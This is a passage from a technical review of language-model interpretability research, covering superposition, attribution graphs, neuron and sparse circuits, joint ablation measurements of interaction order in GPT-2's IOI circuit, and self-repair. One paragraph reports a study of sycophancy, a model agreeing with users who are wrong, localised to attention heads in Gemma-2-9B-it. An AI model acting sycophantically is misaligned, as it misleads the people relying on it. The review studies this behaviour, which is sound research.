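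### Superposition

Neurons are the obvious small component, but many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines as a layer of dimension n representing many more than n features as directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gives an intuitive reason to expect it: large language models store information about little-known people, and there are presumably more such people than neurons.

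Two neurons can represent three features if the features point in directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the second feature is active, a component that reads the first gets −0.5 instead of 0, and a threshold at zero removes the error. When the first and second are both active, it gets 0.5 instead of 1, and no threshold can correct that. The arrangement therefore works as long as the features are rarely active together. Because there are fewer neurons than features, features are assigned different combinations of neurons, and each neuron belongs to several combinations.

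This can raise the interaction order among neurons. Suppose a feature is spread over ten neurons that contribute 0.1 each, and a later component responds only if the total exceeds 0.75. Ablating one or two of the neurons doesn't change the response, but ablating any three stops it. The single and pair terms are all 0, and every triple term is 1. If researchers treat the feature as one component, the order is 1. Without the threshold, the neurons' effects would be additive, so the order would be 1 either way and only the number of components would differ.

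### Whether superposition worsens with scale

A common hypothesis is that superposition gets worse as models grow, because they learn new features faster than they gain neurons. Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so the available measurements use substitutes, and their results conflict.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) used tokens as the features. It compared the vectors that models use to score possible next tokens, across four model families ranging from about 100M to 70B parameters. All the models had far more tokens than dimensions, so all were in superposition. But the average squared overlap between two token vectors fell roughly in proportion to 1/width, so doubling the width roughly halved the interference between a typical pair. This counts against the claim, but a vocabulary is a fixed list. If larger models also keep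 more features active at once, the total interference might not fall.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for neurons that recur in independently trained models. They ran the same text through two models and kept the pairs of neurons that were each other's closest match. In language models from about 100M to 30B parameters, the number of such neurons grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. Over that range the total rises about 50-fold, so the recurring neurons become 7 to 15 times as numerous while their share falls to between 14% and 31% of its starting value. They also respond to narrower sets of inputs in larger models, while the growing remainder stays less selective. Each side of the debate can cite this result, depending on whether it looks at the number of clean neurons or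 at their share. (A neuron without a match in another model is not necessarily in superposition, though the theory that Dravid and colleagues offer for the trend assumes that it is.)

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) trained simple classifiers to detect over 100 features from small numbers of neurons in seven models with 70M to 6.9B parameters. On average, larger models represented features with fewer neurons, but individual features followed several patterns.

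Some of the measurements may not capture superposition. A neuron that responds to both river banks and savings banks appears to mix two concepts, but it may only be responding to the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested nine models from 110M to 70B parameters and found that about 57% of the input pairs that made neurons appear to mix concepts shared a word form. *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (2024) raises a different problem. Doubling a model's width and dividing its depth by four halves the number of neurons but keeps the number of parameters the same, with little effect on performance. If equal performance means equally many features, the number of features per neuron doubles without any change in model size. A trend in superposition could therefore come from the models' shapes instead of their size.

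### Attribution graphs

Researchers who accept superposition usually replace neurons with learned features. A transcoder is a separate network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, using only a few of its many features at a time. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

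Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. The best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. To study one prompt, the researchers add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, so that every internal value matches the original exactly. They then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and the added corrections (error nodes). Each connection shows how much one node contributes to another.

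These graphs can have millions of connections, so the researchers prune them. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes. In that graph, features and tokens supplied 70% of the input to the important nodes, and the rest came from errors or pruned nodes. The share from features and tokens was 87% with 236 nodes and 58% with 27.

Two models with different dictionaries aren't enough to show a trend with model size. The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model left 11.5% of the MLP output unexplained, with an average of 88 features active per token. The largest for Haiku left 21.7% unexplained, with an average of 235 active. Haiku may really use more features per token, or its 30-million-feature dictionary may cover less of what the model does.

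Published re-implementations use fairly small models. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen list Gemma-2-2B, a 1B Llama and Qwen3-4B. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports results for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, where 20–30% of the variance in the MLP outputs remained unexplained. It doesn't compare sizes either.

### What the graphs leave out

In an attribution graph, the input to every feature is a sum of contributions, so the graph looks additive whatever the model does. Interactions can still occur in several places where the graph doesn't show them.

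One source of interaction is a feature's threshold. If a feature needs a total of 1.5 to activate and receives 1 from each of two inputs, the graph shows two equal contributions. But ablating either input turns the feature off, so the two form an AND gate.

Error nodes can hide whole interaction terms. Suppose part of a model computes a + b + 0.5ab, and the transcoder has learned only a + b. On a prompt where a = b = 1, the true output is 2.5. The features supply 2 and the error node supplies the remaining 0.5, so the graph matches the model. But the error node has no inputs, so it stays at 0.5 when a researcher ablates a. The graph then predicts a drop from 2.5 to 1.5, while the model drops to 1. The pair term, which is the drop from ablating both inputs minus the drops from ablating each alone, is −0.5 for the model and 0 for the graph.

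With the 10-million-feature dictionary for the 18-layer model, about 39% of the influence on the output traced back to error nodes before any pruning. Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether changing features in the graph's version of the model had the same effects as changing them in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two versions pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. On an obfuscated request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not explain what triggered the refusal.

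The way attribution graphs handle attention causes a more systematic omission. An attention head moves a value v between token positions in proportion to an attention weight, which depends on the product of a query q from the receiving position and a key k from the sending position. Ignoring normalization, the result is qkv, which has order 3, like the three-component chain (AND). Attribution graphs freeze the attention weights at their values on the prompt, so qk becomes a constant and only the order-1 term v remains.

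When a model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", an induction head finds the earlier "Sally" because it follows an "Aunt", as the next word will. The graph for Haiku shows only that the earlier "Sally" leads to the prediction "Sally", and omits the interaction, which is the match between the two "Aunts".

A follow-up, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), explains attention weights in terms of pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side, and adds this information to the graphs. The drawback is the large number of pairs, about 10,000 for two positions with about a hundred active features each.

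Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even when they are part of the explanation. Haiku has features for declining to answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. It answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because those features for declining are off.

### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons are part of the original model, so circuits made of them need no error nodes. Researchers long thought these circuits needed too many neurons to be useful. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that this was partly because earlier comparisons used the output of an MLP layer, after its last matrix has mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons before this step made circuits about 100 times smaller.

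On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's logit difference almost perfectly. Removing only those neurons destroyed nearly all of the behavior, so the other neurons could not fully replace them. The neuron circuits were about as small as circuits made of learned features. Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 2B and 9B to support this conclusion, but did not measure how circuits change with model size.

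The list of neurons was much shorter than the list of their connections. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. By contrast, the largest Pythia model's circuit for subject-verb agreement had 386 connections between attention heads and MLP layers. The models and methods also differ, but the gap is so large that most of it probably comes from the choice of components. The count of 200 neurons also excludes attention heads.

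For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the method selected 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 of these with clear meanings and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Treating a group as one component would hide any redundancy or interaction between its neurons.

Learned features and neurons overlap more than the debate over which to use suggests. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 transcoders for models from 1B to 27B parameters and found that many features are near-copies of single neurons. In late layers, these copies often account for about half of all feature activity. In the Gemma 3 family, their share of the dictionary rises with model size, from 3.6% at 1B to 17.7% at 27B. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the rise to the number of neurons growing while the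 number of features in the dictionary stayed fixed, so it may not mean that larger models have less superposition.

The other features are harder to trust. They varied more between training runs and, in the model tested, did almost nothing to help the transcoder match the MLP layer's response to small changes. But some of them represent things that no neuron does. Given a pair of adjacent words, the best transcoder feature was most active on that exact pair about 76% of the time, and the best neuron almost never. Such a feature stores an AND of two words, like c in the example above. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents these features. If it doesn't, the transcoder has lowered the interaction order by adding a component that the model lacks.

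### Models trained to have small circuits

Researchers can also train a model whose components are easier to separate, instead of choosing better components for an existing model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss.

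The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects that a token is an opening quote, and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. Even in this small circuit, the interaction order should be at least 2, because the head's output depends on both the key to find the quote and the value to copy its type. In a circuit for counting brackets, the researchers merged some redundant nodes by hand, and they warn that this can hide superposition.

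When Gao and colleagues widened the model but kept the number of nonzero weights constant, circuits got smaller and performance improved. This is the opposite of the growth in the Pythia models, but ordinary scaling adds nonzero weights along with width, so the experiment didn't test it. They had not found a way to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still lists unstable training and scalability as the method's main limitation. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many single nonzero weights in these models have an understandable role, far more than in ordinary models, but it also used small models.

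In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) started with already trained models instead. They gave every attention link between two tokens an on-off gate and trained the model to close as many gates as possible without exceeding a set loss. GPT-2 (124M parameters) kept 0.22% of its links and OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, with a slight increase in loss. Explaining 90% of the logit difference on a copying prompt took 61 heads in the original GPT-2 and nine in the sparse version. Across tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. Since a model can do a task about equally well with circuits of very different sizes, part of the circuit size in an ordinary model reflects how it was trained. GPT-2 and OLMo-7B were tested on different tasks, so the results don't show how circuit size changes with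 model size.

| Study | Components | Models | Example of circuit size | Left unexplained | Trend with model size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | Transcoder features | 18-layer model, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 55 nodes for one acronym | 11.5% and 21.7% of MLP output; attention weights | No |
| Arora and colleagues | MLP neurons | Llama 3.1 8B | About 200 neurons for agreement | Almost none of the logit difference; role of attention heads | No |
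| Gao and colleagues | Neurons, channels, single weights | Small Python models | 12 nodes for closing a string | A small loss, fixed in advance | Yes, for width with nonzero weights held constant |
| Draye and colleagues | Heads and attention links | GPT-2, OLMo-7B | 9 heads for copying in GPT-2 | 10% of the logit difference | No |

None of these studies measured interaction order. To compare it across model sizes using learned features, researchers would also have to decide how large each model's dictionary should be. If a large model gets a dictionary the same size as a small model's, more of its computation may end up in the error nodes. If it gets a larger dictionary, the features become more specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Features also became less general as the dictionary grew. Much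 of what a larger dictionary adds isn't reproducible. When Shabalin and Piotrowski increased one from about 32,000 features to a million, the number that reappeared in a second training run rose only from 9,800 to 22,000. Heads and neurons avoid this problem because the architecture fixes them, so two studies of the same model start from the same list of components.

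## Joint ablation experiments that measure interactions directly

Researchers can measure an interaction by ablating components together and comparing the damage with the total damage from ablating each one alone. GPT-2 small's IOI circuit suits this test because Wang and colleagues had already sorted its heads by function and identified three name movers and eight backup name movers. Gong and colleagues zeroed these heads' outputs on four sets of 96 prompts. The intact model's logit difference averaged 2.57.

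| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating the name movers lowers the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, and ablating the backups lowers it by 0.30. Ablating both groups lowers it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of the effects of ablating each of the eleven heads alone. Random sets of the same size had roughly additive effects. If we treat each group as one component, the pair term is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, so more than half of the joint effect is an interaction. The model keeps about half of its logit difference without any of the eleven heads, so other components must also support the correct name.

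### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues designed a method, conditional co-ablation, to find the backups of a known set of components. It measures every other head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after ablating the known set. The head's score is the growth between the two:

score(u) = size of u's effect without the known set − size of u's effect in the intact model

Here an effect is the change in the scores of all possible next tokens, not only the two names. Its size is the variance of those changes, with each token weighted by the probability that the intact model gives it. Raising every token's score by the same amount does not change the probabilities, so that effect has size zero. A head that matters equally in both conditions also gets a size of zero, however important it is.

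The second condition lets the method distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues use a small example to prove that scores from the intact model can't always do this. In the example, the output is q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 while the name movers work and 0 once they are removed, and b is the activation of a backup, normally 1. Another component, n, also has an activation of 1 but does not affect the output.

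In the intact model, q = 1, so b's multiplier, 1 − q, is zero and the output is 1 whatever the value of b. Ablating b therefore has no effect, and the gradient with respect to b is zero. The same is true of n, which also has the same activation as b, so any score computed from activation, gradient and ablation effect must rank the two components equally. Once the name movers are ablated, q = 0 and the output is b. Ablating b now reduces the output from 1 to 0, while ablating n still has no effect.

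This proves only that such a model is possible, and a real backup may be partly active before any ablation. It also applies only to scores that measure one component at a time. In GPT-2 small, the backups' activity rises and falls with that of the name movers even in the intact model, and Gong and colleagues could find most of the backups from that correlation.

A second proof relates the score to interaction order. The effect of head u after ablating a set S is E(S and u) − E(S). Both quantities are sums of interaction terms, and every term without u appears in both and cancels. This leaves u's single term and every term that joins u to some part of S. If S is three name movers and u is a backup, these are one single term, three pairs, three triples and one group of four. Subtracting u's effect in the intact model removes the single term, so the growth in the backup's effect equals the sum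 of seven interactions of orders 2 to 4.

The method gets this sum without measuring the seven terms separately, so it doesn't show how much each one contributes. In the toy case with three redundant copies, ablating two of them raises the third's effect from 0 to 1, and this increase comes entirely from the triple term. With only two copies, ablating one raises the other's effect by the same amount, but the increase comes from the pairwise term. Interactions of opposite sign can also cancel in the sum. Because the score compares the sizes of effects and ignores their signs, a head whose effect switches from harmful to equally helpful scores zero.

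### How well the method finds backups

To test conditional co-ablation, Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers and checked how high the eight known backups ranked. Their main measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. Ranking heads by their single effects in the intact model scored 0.603, and the best of the gradient methods they tried on the intact model scored 0.665. Measuring the heads only after ablating the name movers scored 0.758, because heads that were already important before the ablation also rank high.

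The ranking was less accurate at the top, with only four of the eight known backups among the top eight heads and about six among the top 20. Dividing the two effect sizes instead of subtracting them worked better, with an ROC-AUC of 0.984 and all eight backups in the top 20. Some of the other highly ranked heads may be real backups too, since Wang and colleagues chose their eight with an arbitrary threshold.

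The ranking depends on which heads are ablated first. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Ablating these groups instead gave an average ROC-AUC of only 0.40, so damage alone doesn't reveal the backups.

They also tested whether the selected heads compensate for ablated name movers. They ablated the name movers and froze other heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that those heads could not respond to the ablation. Freezing the eight known backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, freezing the method's top eight by 0.90, and freezing random groups of eight by 0.27 on average, with a wide spread.

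Gong and colleagues also ran a stricter test of whether ablating the selected heads has the same effect as ablating the known backups. They ablated the name movers together with the method's top eight heads, then compared each prompt's logit difference with the result of ablating the name movers and known backups. The average gap was 0.99, against 1.24 for random heads, which is a weaker match than they suggest. The output probabilities matched better, with a KL divergence of 0.17, against 0.47 for random heads.

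Gong and colleagues also measured how much each head adds directly to the logit difference. When they ablated the name movers, the known backups' combined contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the remaining 133 heads rose slightly more, from −0.77 to 0.39. By this measure, about half of the compensation comes from heads outside the documented backup group.

### Splitting the IOI interaction by order

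Gong and colleagues don't report the size of the interaction at each order, but their averages allow a partial split. The eight backups have single effects that add up to 0.37 in the intact model and about 0.82 after the name movers are gone. The increase of 0.45 must come from terms that join one backup to one or more name movers. The rest of the joint effect, 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.82 = 0.20, comes from terms with at least two backups. The backups' own joint effect (0.30, against a sum of 0.37) divides this remainder further:

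| Part of the joint effect | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| The three name movers together | 0.28 |
| Single effects of the eight backups | 0.37 |
| One backup with one or more name movers (orders 2 to 4) | 0.45 |
| Two or more backups without name movers | −0.07 |
| Two or more backups with one or more name movers (order 3 or higher) | 0.27 |
| Total | 1.30 |

The 0.27 in the fifth row cannot come from pairs, because each of its terms contains at least three heads. If the averages are accurate, an exact account of this ablation therefore needs terms of at least order 3, and any sum of single and pair terms leaves about a fifth of the joint effect unexplained. The true highest order could be anything up to 11, since large terms of opposite sign may cancel within a row.

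Pair interactions may still be enough for some purposes, such as ranking heads. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads using only their pair interactions with the name movers, the ROC-AUC was 0.927, almost as high as the 0.941 they got using all orders. This is the closest their work comes to comparing explanations of different orders, but ranking heads is easier than predicting how much damage an ablation will do.

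### Tests on eight other models

No other model has a documented set of backups, so Gong and colleagues tested the other models differently. They gave each model a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact copy. A model can predict the copy only by looking back at the original, which it does mainly with induction heads. They took the four strongest induction heads as the known set, used conditional co-ablation to choose ten more heads, and ablated all 14. They then divided the resulting damage by the damage from ablating the same four heads plus ten random ones.

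| Model | Ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation | Ten heads chosen by single ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.99 | 2.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.46 | 3.15 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 2.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.89 | 3.82 |

Ablating the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than ablating random heads in all eight models, but the damage ratios show no trend with model size. The ratios also don't measure interactions, because the damage includes each head's individual effect. In three models, ablating the heads with the largest individual effects did more damage than ablating those chosen by conditional co-ablation. The method therefore finds important heads in many models, but these results don't show how much of that importance appears only when other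 heads are ablated.

Its success on IOI also carried over only weakly to other mechanisms in GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues ablated four kinds of heads, each on three prompt formats, and compared the remaining heads' scores with how much each head compensated. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12.

### The interaction inside activation patching

Conditional co-ablation measures how a head interacts with a chosen group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead measured how it interacts with everything else in the model. Their method takes four runs, which combine a component's clean or corrupted output with the clean or corrupted state of the rest of the model. If Y is the logit difference, then

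interaction = Y(both clean) − Y(only the component clean) − Y(only the rest clean) + Y(both corrupted).

This is the component's noising effect minus its denoising effect. For the name mover L9H9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), it is 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281. The head can supply the answer almost by itself, but the intact model performs almost as well without it.

The induction head L5H5 shows the opposite pattern, with a denoising effect of 0.02 and an interaction of 1.06. Restoring its signal that a name is repeated does little if the rest of the run comes from a prompt with no repeated name. Ranking heads by noising therefore underrates several name movers and backups, while ranking them by denoising misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name.

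Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove a limit on how large the interaction can be:

|interaction| ≤ (change in the component's output) × (change in the rest) × (maximum curvature)

The two changes are how far the component's output and everything that bypasses it move when the corrupted prompt replaces the clean one. Curvature measures how far the later layers' response is from linear. For example, suppose the later layers add their inputs and square the total. If the component contributes 2 and the rest contributes 3, the interaction is 25 − 4 − 9 + 0 = 12. The second derivative of the square is 2 everywhere, so the limit is also 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. In a real model, the curvature varies and the changes have many dimensions, so the interaction can be far below the limit.

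The limit suggests that an interaction should shrink as the change in a component's output gets smaller. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked this on six IOI heads by moving each head's output gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one. The size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance from the clean value.

Interactions were much rarer in transformers compiled from known programs, which researchers often use to test circuit-finding methods. In 99 of 129 such programs, every interaction was zero to within 0.00001. The compiler stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so most effects are additive. A method can therefore do well on these benchmarks even if it can't handle the interactions in a trained language model.

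### When ablating more heads does less damage

The clearest example of an interaction between large groups comes from ablating the whole IOI circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced heads' outputs with their values on prompts containing three unrelated names, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompt pairs:

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
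| The 118 heads outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating every head lowers the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from ablating the circuit alone. Ablating every head did less damage in 860 of the 1,000 pairs. Ablating only the heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so the interaction between the two groups is 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, or about −2.5. The outside heads help the model choose the right name while the circuit is intact, but they push it toward the wrong one once the circuit is ablated, so ablating them too raises the logit difference by about 1.1. A faithfulness test ablates the outside heads only while the circuit is intact, so it would measure their helpful effect and miss the harmful one.

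Smaller groups show both redundancy and dependence. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a duplicate token, induction or previous token head that feeds it. Every pair term was negative, from −0.004 to −0.503, as in the toy chain. Once one head in a pair is removed, the other has less input to use or its output has less effect.

The backup heads responded unevenly to the removal of the name movers. Of the four that most resemble name movers, three had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. L11H2 changed the most, lowering the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model and raising it by 0.24 without the name movers. The changes across all eight backups add up to about 1.06, and L11H2 accounts for more than half of that. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Gong and colleagues, who set heads to zero instead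 of replacing their outputs with values from another prompt. But they suggest that a few heads do most of the compensating, and that the most important of them lowers the model's preference for the correct answer when the model is intact.

The same few components can also be both redundant and dependent on one another. On Greater-Than, ablating GPT-2 small's second MLP layer lowers the score by 0.374, and ablating the third lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, so each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other. The first MLP layer has negative pair terms with each of the next three, as expected if those layers depend on its output.

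### Whether these interactions grow with model size

Vaidyanathan and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on size by comparing how noising and denoising rank a model's heads. When corrupted prompts differ substantially from the clean ones, the correlation between the two rankings in GPT-2 small is about 0.51 on both IOI and Greater-Than. The correlation is lower in larger models, falling as far as 0.15 on IOI (in GPT-2 medium) and 0.10 on Greater-Than (in GPT-2 XL).

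The decline is not steady. GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, has the lowest value for IOI, although the comparison also included GPT-2 XL and models from the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Greater-Than could not be tested on Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1 because they don't produce the two-digit ending as a single token. The choice of prompts also matters. Even in GPT-2 small, the correlation reached 0.996 on subject-verb agreement, where the clean and corrupted prompts differ by one word.

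The correlation also does not measure interaction order. In the toy case with redundant copies, ablating one copy has an effect of 0 and restoring one has an effect of 1, so the interaction is −1. This value is the same whether there are two copies or a hundred, although the order rises from 2 to 100. The calculation treats the rest of the model as one unit, so it can show that a component interacts with something but not how many other components are involved.

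The number of heads could also affect the correlation. GPT-2 medium has 384 heads, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small. If most of the extra heads have almost no effect on the task, tiny interactions could change their ranking and lower the correlation without changing how the model produces its answer. Comparing only heads with substantial effects would be more informative.

### Joint effects in other models

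Other studies have looked for joint effects outside the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, usually without the single ablations needed to distinguish interactions from sums of individual effects. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) grouped heads using only the model's weights. For each pair, the method measures how closely the directions the earlier head writes to in the residual stream match those the later head reads from. In GPT-2 small, one group has 30 heads, including all five induction heads.

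Wang then tested the group on copying repeated random tokens. Fixing the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7% of the model's ability to use the earlier copy. Fixing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, and fixing random groups with the same number of heads in each layer removed about 1.9%. Wang describes the other 25 heads as individually almost inactive and concludes that they hold redundant machinery. That would be a strong interaction, but these percentages don't establish it, because the two groups' effects would be additive if ablating the 25 heads alone removed about 34%.

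The group ablation gave similar results in six models, up to Pythia-2.8B. But in the larger ones, the group can contain more than half of the heads in a layer, so ablating it no longer isolates a small mechanism. The weights show no consistent trend with model size. From Pythia-160M to Pythia-6.9B, the share of head pairs that match better than chance rises from 50% to 84% for connections into a later head's keys, but falls from 65% to 50% for connections into its queries. A strong match shows that one head could influence another, but not that their effects on a task interact.

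In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They prompted Gemma-2-9B-it to agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, then ablated attention heads. In the warmth condition, ablating two heads in layer 22 together was much more disruptive than ablating either alone, and the paper calls them synergistic. Ablating other pairs together did little more damage than ablating one head alone, which suggests redundancy. Even when all ablated together, the most important heads for this condition accounted for less than 5% of their layer's effect.

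Two heads whose effects simply add can do more damage together than either does alone, so greater joint damage is not enough to show an interaction. The KL divergence that Jain and colleagues used makes interactions harder to judge, because it grows roughly with the square of small changes in the token scores. If ablating either of two heads shifts the scores by the same small amount in the same direction, and these shifts add, ablating both gives about four times the KL divergence of ablating one. That is double the sum of the single effects, even though the heads don't interact in their effects on the scores. Conditional co-ablation avoids this problem by subtracting the token scores before squaring.

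*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) compared joint ablations with sums of single ablations in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The study found a separate IOI circuit for each of five pairs of names. Three of the circuits included both an attention head and an MLP layer. The study measured the interaction within one head-MLP pair in each of these three, and the relative sizes were 0.12, 0.33 and 0.07. This confirms that such interactions exist in a model about twelve times the size of GPT-2 small, but three prompts, with one arbitrarily chosen head-MLP pair for each, are too few to compare the two models.

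Khemais also measured interactions in five small transformers trained on an artificial task, splitting each interaction into a part within layers and a part between layers. The median size was 0.30 for the whole interaction and 0.59 for the part between layers. The two parts often partly cancelled, so a joint ablation that looks nearly additive can contain interactions larger than the total suggests.

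### Statistical synergy between heads

Researchers can also study interactions without ablating anything, by recording how components' activity varies together and measuring redundancy and synergy. In information theory, two components are redundant if they carry the same information about something, and synergistic if some information is available only from both together. For example, seeing one of two fair coin tosses doesn't help you guess whether they match, but seeing both gives you the answer, so all of the information about whether they match is synergistic.

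Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied this idea to models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They had each model write 100-token responses to prompts covering six kinds of task and recorded the size of every head's output at each token. (For the DeepSeek model, they used expert modules instead of heads. These are subnetworks that are active for only some tokens.) From these records, they estimated how much synergy and redundancy each pair of heads had over time, then averaged the results for each head and ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant.

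The middle layers were mostly synergistic, and the early and late layers were mostly redundant. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the transformer's design alone doesn't explain it. Ablating the most synergistic heads first changed the models' outputs more than ablating heads in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced accuracy on math problems more than adding it to random or redundant heads.

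These experiments show that the synergistic heads are important, but not that their effects are non-additive, because Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues didn't compare the effect of ablating several heads at once with the sum of their individual effects. The random heads came from the whole model, so the result may only reflect that the middle layers matter more. The measure also uses only the size of each head's output and leaves out its direction, which determines what information the head passes to later layers. Two heads could have strongly related activity and still make additive contributions.

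The results can't be used to compare the amount of synergy in different models, because the researchers rescaled each model's ranking to run from 0 to 1 to put the models on one graph. This shows where in a model synergy is highest, but removes any difference in its overall level. The calculation also considers only pairs of heads, so it would miss information that becomes available only from three or more.

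Gong and colleagues' work gives some idea of how well statistical relationships predict causal ones. Ranking heads by how closely their activity followed that of the name movers identified the backups with an ROC-AUC of 0.93, nearly as good as conditional co-ablation. But ablating the top eight heads from that ranking reproduced the effect of ablating the known backups much less well, with a KL divergence of 0.47, compared with 0.17 for conditional co-ablation. Random heads also gave 0.47.

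### The missing comparison across orders and sizes

None of these six studies fits explanations of increasing interaction order to joint ablations across a range of model sizes. Doing so would mean choosing a group of heads, ablating many combinations of them and testing how well explanations limited to single effects, pairs or triples predict the results of combinations not used in the fit. The eleven name movers and backups in GPT-2 small have only 2,048 combinations. At the speed Gong and colleagues report for single ablations, running all of them on 48 prompts would take less than a minute on one GPU.

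The harder part is choosing comparable groups in larger models, where nobody has documented the backups. If researchers chose eleven heads in every model, they might capture the whole mechanism in a small model but only part of it in a large one. If the group grew with the model, the highest possible order would grow too, so researchers would need to report the order required for a fixed accuracy instead of the highest order present.

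## Self-repair in small and large models

The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are an example of self-repair, in which other components change their output after an ablation and offset part of the damage. Each of these responses is an interaction. The best comparison so far found that larger models repair less of the damage, although more of their heads respond to it. If larger models repaired more, single ablations would reveal less about them, and explanations would have to cover more groups of components.

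### From backup heads to ordinary text

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair in 2022, when they found the backup name movers. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers of a 7B Chinchilla model on factual prompts and saw later layers compensate. They called this the Hydra effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text. They started from a head's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the correct next token's score if nothing later in the model reacts. Then they applied resample ablation to the head and measured how far the score actually fell:

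self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

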